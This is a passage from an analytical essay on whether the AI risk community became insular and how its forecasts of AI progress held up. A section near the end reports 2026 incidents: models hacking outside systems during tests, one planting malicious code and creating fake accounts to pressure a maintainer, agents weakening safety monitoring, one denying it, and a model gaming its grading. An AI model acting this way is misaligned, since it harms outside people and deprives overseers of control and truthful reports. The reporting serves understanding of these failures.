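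The critics' reply shows that insiders could use the norm to shut people out, but not how often they used it to exclude people they would otherwise have let in. A grantmaker who wants applicants to understand the field's ideas would probably want this even without Vaughan's model.

### Before and after 2023

Each explanation implies something different about what should have happened as the subject became famous.

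| If the main cause was | then |
|---|---|
| fidelity norms | the field should have opened up once organisations turned to mass outreach, and groups that ignored the norms should be less closed |
| a few large funders | it should stay closed until grantees can manage without the biggest donor |
| shared homes and workplaces | it should stay closed for as long as jobs and friendships cluster in the same places |
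| self-selection | newcomers should become more varied as the subject seems less strange |
| academic stigma | ties with universities should grow once the subject is respectable |
| commercial secrecy | outsiders should have found the research harder to check from about 2022, even as public interest rose |

Outreach did increase, and not only through MIRI's change of priorities. Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in 2023, and he and Soares later published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026, Axios treated the possibility of extinction as mainstream news in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, while observing that AI researchers' talk of probabilities sounds foreign to most people.

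The field also grew quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number of full-time workers at AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, or roughly 40% growth a year. Technical staff doubled to 600, and staff in areas such as policy and advocacy grew from 100 to 500. The count leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label, and it includes some ethics institutes with broader interests. If the count is roughly right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people arrived after 2022, so newcomers outnumber those who joined when the old norms were strongest.

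Funding grew later and even faster. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Manifund's figures for all funders total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. But an earlier LessWrong version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from the "newly converted".

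If fidelity norms had been the main cause, three years of outreach and a near-tripling of staff should have made a visible difference, but some reports suggest they didn't. In April 2026 Transformer described a field whose people still mostly talked to each other. A month earlier, its reporter had watched a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign demanded a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about OpenAI's 2023 boardroom dispute that few passers-by could have understood. This is one reporter's impression of one afternoon in an unusual city, but the organisers weren't following anything like Vaughan's model.

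Some of the same people still advise on funding. The new fund Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, on the advice of part-time evaluators. The 15 evaluators it had confirmed by November 2026 include Yudkowsky, Soares, Scott Alexander, Ngo and Benson-Tilsen, who were all involved in these debates long before the public was. They know the subject extremely well, but an applicant who thinks the whole approach is mistaken would still have reason to expect difficulty winning their support.

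The stigma explanation fits the evidence better, at least in part. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Respectability therefore brought people in, but it didn't automatically connect them to neighbouring fields. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore established conferences and reinvent existing methods. Much of the money for training newcomers, at MATS and elsewhere, comes from the same tight circle of donors.

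Critics have two answers to the failed prediction. The first is that the early recruits are now in charge. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 70% of the 700 newcomers got in through someone in the original group. Then 890 of the 1,100 people in the field, or 81%, would either belong to that group or have got in through it, although the group itself is only 36% of the field. The example shows how slowly a network can open up after the policy that shaped it has ended. If this happened, comparing the field before and after 2023 can't rule out that the norms did damage earlier.

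The second answer is that the old caution never fully ended. According to Manifund, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process now says it doesn't want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. It also refuses to work with people who advocate violence. That refusal is easy to defend, but deciding what counts as coarse depends much more on the funder's taste. When a donor makes a communication norm a condition for a grant, the norm and the concentration of money can no longer be treated as separate causes.

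### Reluctance to talk about extinction

The best-known complaint that the caution continued is Gabriel Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, published in February 2026. Alfour devised the strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. He argues that most politicians and ordinary people have never heard that AI might cause extinction, and that they care about it once they are told. Policy experts had warned him that politicians couldn't hear about extinction risk, and some had advised talking about "current issues" instead. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers anyway, and 112 of them publicly supported its campaign.

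Alfour uses "the Spectre" to name the opposing tendency, in which the community keeps finding respectable alternatives to telling people plainly about extinction. Someone who fears extinction can invest in Anthropic, join an AI company's safety team, test models for dangerous abilities, or work at a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers. Alfour says that each choice is defensible, but that together they caused the public to hear about the danger ten years too late. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares similarly calls many people in the community "far too cowardly", especially in policy. He had urged the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety, to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction.

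If Alfour is right, organisations were still holding back in 2026, which would help to explain why the field hadn't opened up. But the behaviour he describes is nearly the opposite of a fidelity norm. An organisation that fears extinction but talks to ministers about deepfakes is leaving out its main idea, which is the kind of loss Vaughan wanted to prevent. The behaviour does resemble a fidelity norm in one respect, because ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) attributes some of the reluctance to a belief that ordinary people "would never get it".

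Alfour's own explanation also reverses the critics' order of events, with the closed community coming first and producing the cautious way of talking. He thinks people avoid the subject partly to keep their friends in a community with close ties to AI companies, and to protect insiders' status and influence. Caution and insularity would then go together even if the caution had done nothing to close the community.

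Others doubt that fear is the main reason. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) also noticed that longtermists had moved towards other risks from AI. She suggested that some had changed their minds because alignment looked more promising, AI was advancing quickly and they were worried about the American government. She thought social pressures were a plausible cause too, and was unsure how much weight to give the shift. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by someone fairly new to AI safety, describes an impression that much of the field's public communication had centred on catastrophe, which is the opposite of Alfour's. Both impressions could be accurate, since people who write for newspapers may say different things from people who brief ministers.

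### Whether plain speakers are less closed

ControlAI is a useful test case because it approached strangers directly and told them its main message at once. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author (2026) report that by May 2026 ControlAI had persuaded 125 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies to sign a statement that mentions extinction and asks for binding regulation. About three staff worked on parliament over the 16-month campaign, and they began with no contacts. About half of the politicians who met them and did not already support the cause later signed.

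The pair compared this with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 8 supporters a month, against roughly 4 for Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a climate bill. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gained about 10 a month from 2005, but it had more than a hundred staff and only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. The Big Ask also led to the Climate Change Act, a far greater achievement than any of ControlAI's so far. Both writers belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed both facts and asked for criticism.

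A commenter on Alfour's post was less impressed. He counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 supporters. He looked up five of them and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. He also pointed out that 33 MPs had just signed an unrelated motion critical of AI, so such signatures may be easy to get. The director of a French group that does similar work disagreed and called the result impressive.

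Either way, the campaign shows that many politicians will listen to a short, blunt message about extinction, which weakens the case for reticence. It is little evidence of whether ControlAI is itself less insular, which would depend on whom it hires, whose criticism it seeks and whether it changes its mind. The post and its comments give some reason to doubt it. Alfour tells readers who instinctively object that they are looking for reasons to discount clear evidence, and asks them to consider why those were their first thoughts. When the commenter persisted, Alfour told him that he had probably been "triggered". The critics of fidelity norms had complained that members could dismiss any objection as a misunderstanding. Alfour rejects the community's caution, but he similarly attributes objections to something wrong with the objector's thinking.

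Mass media brought in at least one person whom a campus organiser would probably have missed. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he found Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. He now runs two groups that try to reach ordinary families through their worries about children, jobs and data centres. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, hired him to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he had told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording. Transformer's account of his career supports both sides, since mass media reached a different kind of recruit, but the organisation that hired him soon had reason to wish it had been more careful.

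### Fields without a fidelity norm

Cold fusion research shows that a community can become insular without fidelity norms. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop device, which was a very incautious way to present the result. Other laboratories failed to reproduce it, and within months most physicists had dismissed the subject. The researchers who carried on set up their own conferences and publications and depended on a few sympathetic backers. Stigma and self-selection were apparently enough to isolate them.

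Farm animal advocacy is a closer comparison to AI safety. Its charities have long used undercover films and public pressure on supermarkets, which reach millions of people with very little nuance. Yet mass communication didn't by itself bring the field a varied set of donors. Lewars describes a similar dependence on Coefficient Giving, which is widely thought to be the field's largest funder worldwide.

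Cold fusion and farm animal campaigning are both imperfect comparisons. Physicists rejected cold fusion after trying to reproduce it, whereas most academics who dismissed AI risk had never examined the arguments closely. Farm animal campaigning shares a major funder and many people with EA, so it may have picked up some of EA's habits. Lewars's evidence is also about money, and doesn't cover whether campaigners defer to a few thinkers or avoid outside review. Both cases still suggest that a community can become closed without a fidelity norm, but they can't show how much the norm added in a community that already had stigma, few donors and a shared social life.

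MIRI might allow a better comparison because it kept its subject, Berkeley base and best-known thinkers while it moved from private research to addressing the public. If the old policy had made it insular, the people it hires and the outside objections it answers should look noticeably different after 2023. The public events that Transformer describes, such as Soares's book tour and a meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, show that its leaders now talk to different people, but not whether they have become more willing to be corrected.

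## Whether insiders judged AI better than outsiders

A community that listens mainly to itself should make worse predictions than people who listen more widely, and enough time has passed to check some predictions about AI. The AI risk community expected AI to improve quickly and advanced systems to misbehave, and it feared that this would lead to catastrophe. These are separate claims, so the community could be right about how quickly AI improves but wrong about how dangerous it is.

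Insiders are hard to define here. Most forecasting studies compare AI experts with superforecasters or the public, and many AI experts have no connection with EA, so these studies test the critics' claim only indirectly.

### The persuasion tournament

The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had co-led the Good Judgment Project, and his team recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They advertised on the EA Forum with an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. This probably helps explain why 42% of the experts had been to an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

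Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then compared their reasons in teams, and the later stages brought experts and superforecasters together. Each team wrote up the main arguments for high and low estimates.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more if they came close. Persuasive explanations could also win prizes. People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk, but this offers limited support for the sceptics, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are also a small social circle, and they spend a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

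The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money by persuading others.

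The two groups disagreed less about priorities. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%). This may be because they thought work on AI was underfunded.

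*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the stalemate may persist because people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when their forecasts are so distant that they will never be shown to be wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other participants' long-run worry about AI. People who mostly talk to those who agree with them would make that mistake, so this is some evidence of insularity, but it isn't strong, because people of all kinds tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions.

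### What participants thought was wrong with it

Several participants were unimpressed by the discussions. One, whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, said that he wasn't really one and that only about a third of his group had joined in. Another remembered a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. A third participant described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

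Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate across too many questions (59). He would have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype of the kind that had ended in disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

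The sample of experts is a bigger problem. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, and may worry more about AI for that reason. A more representative sample of AI experts might have given a figure below 3%.

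Wording also strongly affects estimates of small probabilities. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An institute employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested this. The tournament's background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

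These faults make the exact medians unreliable, but they are less likely to account for the whole gap between the groups, because a second study with better discussions found a larger gap.

### Eight more weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, wrote and talked on video calls (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other people in EA.

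The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the discussions didn't cause their changes. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups could also summarise the other's arguments well. These sceptics understood the case for worry and still rejected it, which counts against the habit of treating every objection as a misunderstanding.

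The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, so the sceptics' disagreement didn't come from thinking AI would stall. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group's median was 2045. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

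A commenter thought the last difference might be unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. He added that people in AI safety have more reason to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

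Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what might change people's minds by 2030. One of the best candidates was whether an independent evaluator, such as METR, would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Whether their own peers changed their minds was also highly informative for both groups, so deference evidently isn't limited to people who worry about AI.

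### How fast AI improved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. In its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
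| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters, but they also thought each of these outcomes was unlikely. How much credit they deserve depends on how independent the four questions are. If they were fully independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters' (the product of the ratios in the four rows). But all four mostly measure whether AI systems improved faster than people expected. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

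The experts' lead also disappeared outside AI. Climate specialists expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the specialists by more. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, which helped their forecasts in AI but not in climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

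Later forecasts were mostly too slow as well. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had joined an expert panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

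| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
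| AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standard | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everybody. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. Even Todd, an insider who was more bullish than most, gave only 7% for December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

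Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by 2026. This fits the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly even when the technology changes quickly.

Some insiders instead expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. Their forecast of OpenAI's revenue was slightly low. The scenario was still more accurate than forecasts that were years too slow.

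Short-range forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were more accurate than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

Prominent outsiders could be much further off. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks claims by Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, who in November 2024 called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% that year and 22% the next. But one critic doesn't represent outsiders in general, and Luu had earlier found that well-known futurists' predictions were mostly wrong too.

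### A former sceptic's change of mind

Dylan Matthews went to an EA conference in 2015 as a journalist and was dismayed to find people talking mostly about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026), he says he was obviously wrong.

He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks these institutions were bad at prediction or had little reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination, but in this case such arguments worked surprisingly well. He names Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of the community, as recent examples of good forecasters. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who projected $520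 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Investment that year was on course to reach $650–700 billion.

Matthews says he now trusts this community much more, but he doesn't say that people should adopt its estimates of catastrophe. He stresses that its members disagreed about the danger in 2015 and still do, but shared a willingness to believe AI might matter enormously. He is no longer an outsider, since he works for Coefficient Giving, and he thanks the funder's Claire Zabel, among others, for comments on a draft.

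The replies on the EA Forum mostly accepted that the community had been right about AI progress, but a commenter, Henry, doubted that the community had made AI safer. He argued that companies want reliable products, so they might have done much of the same research anyway, and that films had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier. Someone who had once thought AI was "a nothingburger" answered that this was a different debate, and that the community had been right about progress, which was reason enough to agree with Matthews. Defenders pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes. Another commenter objected that these are steps towards safety, and that Henry had asked whether the steps worked.

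Someone else suggested extending the same trust to people who say AI systems may deserve moral consideration. Those people may be right, but having expected large language models to succeed is poor evidence about whether the models are conscious.

The harshest reply was that being right had made things worse. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points out that people from the movement helped to invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants, and worked out early how reliably models improve as they get larger. The second discovery made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. The writer admits that others might have done this anyway. If the argument is correct, the community's forecasts came true partly because its members helped to build AI, so their success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

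### Whether AI systems misbehaved

The community also expected capable systems to do harmful things their makers hadn't intended. Until recently, most of the evidence came from staged experiments, including the research on scheming that Summerfield and his colleagues criticised. In 2026, AI systems did such things to real organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN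 and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute is more informative, because its researchers replayed the scenario with changes. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when the researchers told it the target was a real, unrelated person. When they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm and still cause it.

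OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. ABC News then reported two more in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The community was right about misbehaviour in an important respect, and people who dismissed the idea as science fiction were wrong, but the incidents don't confirm everything it feared. Most of the models were trying to complete an assigned task, and the British test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards turned off. None of these reports describes a system pursuing a lasting goal of its own or trying to take power. There is also no count of how many agents did similar work without trouble, so the cases can't show how common the problem is.

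Some results were reassuring. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) says its model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. The British institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but these models also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they had become safer or just better at recognising tests.

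The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous abilities seriously. Breaking into companies and disabling monitoring are serious enough that the sceptics should probably worry more than they did. But these incidents fall short of the self-copying and shutdown avoidance they had discussed.

### Why the record doesn't settle the risk of catastrophe

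Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic gives a 50% chance that vastly superhuman AI arrives this century, a 20% chance that it is seriously misaligned if it arrives, and a 1% chance that it kills everyone if it is misaligned. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. A worried person who says 90%, 70% and 35% gets 22%. If such AI does arrive this century and is seriously misaligned, the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, to 1%, and the worried person's rises to 35%. They still differ by a factor of 35 because they disagree about whether people could contain a misaligned system.

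The tournament's participants reasoned in roughly this way. The superforecasters who answered a later survey had given a median forecast of 0.225% in the tournament for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, they put the risk at 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. For experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. Both groups would worry more if they learned that AI would progress quickly, but the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'.

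Track records don't settle who is right about catastrophe, because people with good ones disagree about it. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The forecasters most worried about AI and those least worried also gave similar answers to many of the short-range questions, so the 2025 outcomes on those questions can't show which group is right about 2100.

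The experts' better record on AI also wouldn't show that the most worried insiders are right, because the experts disagreed with them. Someone who trusted the experts and the superforecasters equally would average their estimates of the risk of extinction and get about 1.7%. Someone who trusted the experts two and a half times as much because of their forecasts of AI progress would get 2.3%, and even someone who trusted only the experts would get just 3%. That is much lower than the 25% median at CEA's 2026 summit, although the attendees were also counting a permanent loss of power.

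The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence of which side judged better, because neither side expected one by now. If a 20% risk were spread evenly over the years from mid-2023 to 2100, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 would be about 1%.

More accurate forecasters may not solve this. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill fades as the questions become less ordinary. Questions about human extinction are among the least ordinary, because there are no past cases to learn from.

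### Being right and correcting mistakes

A group can also be right without being good at noticing when it is wrong. Suppose that 20 small groups each hold to a different strange prediction, and each has a 5% chance of being right. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them will be right, even if none of them ever listens to a critic. Anyone who then singles out a group that was right will overestimate its judgement. Matthews is aware of this danger, and mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where the same kind of speculation went badly wrong.

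The community did better than a lucky guess would suggest, because several members also made detailed short-range forecasts that held up. But although it was right about AI's importance, it was wrong about much of the detail. Yudkowsky, for example, had imagined a few programmers in a basement who needed little computing power. Judging how well a community corrects itself would require looking at how fast its members dropped ideas like this and whether the critics who spotted the mistake got credit.

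On that test, the recent evidence is mildly favourable. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their predictions and results, and acknowledged that a widely shared graph of theirs contained an error. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 104% of the pace their model implied, but only 66% of the pace on the faulty graph. Todd says he had corrected two systematic mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. But these few people chose to grade themselves in public, and others may have quietly forgotten their predictions.

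Outsiders had trouble correcting themselves too, despite their openness to many sources of information. In a 2021 contest run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. Superforecasters also underestimated progress in the 2022 tournament and in the forecasts that Todd checked. They weren't all the same people, but the later ones could have learned from the earlier misses.
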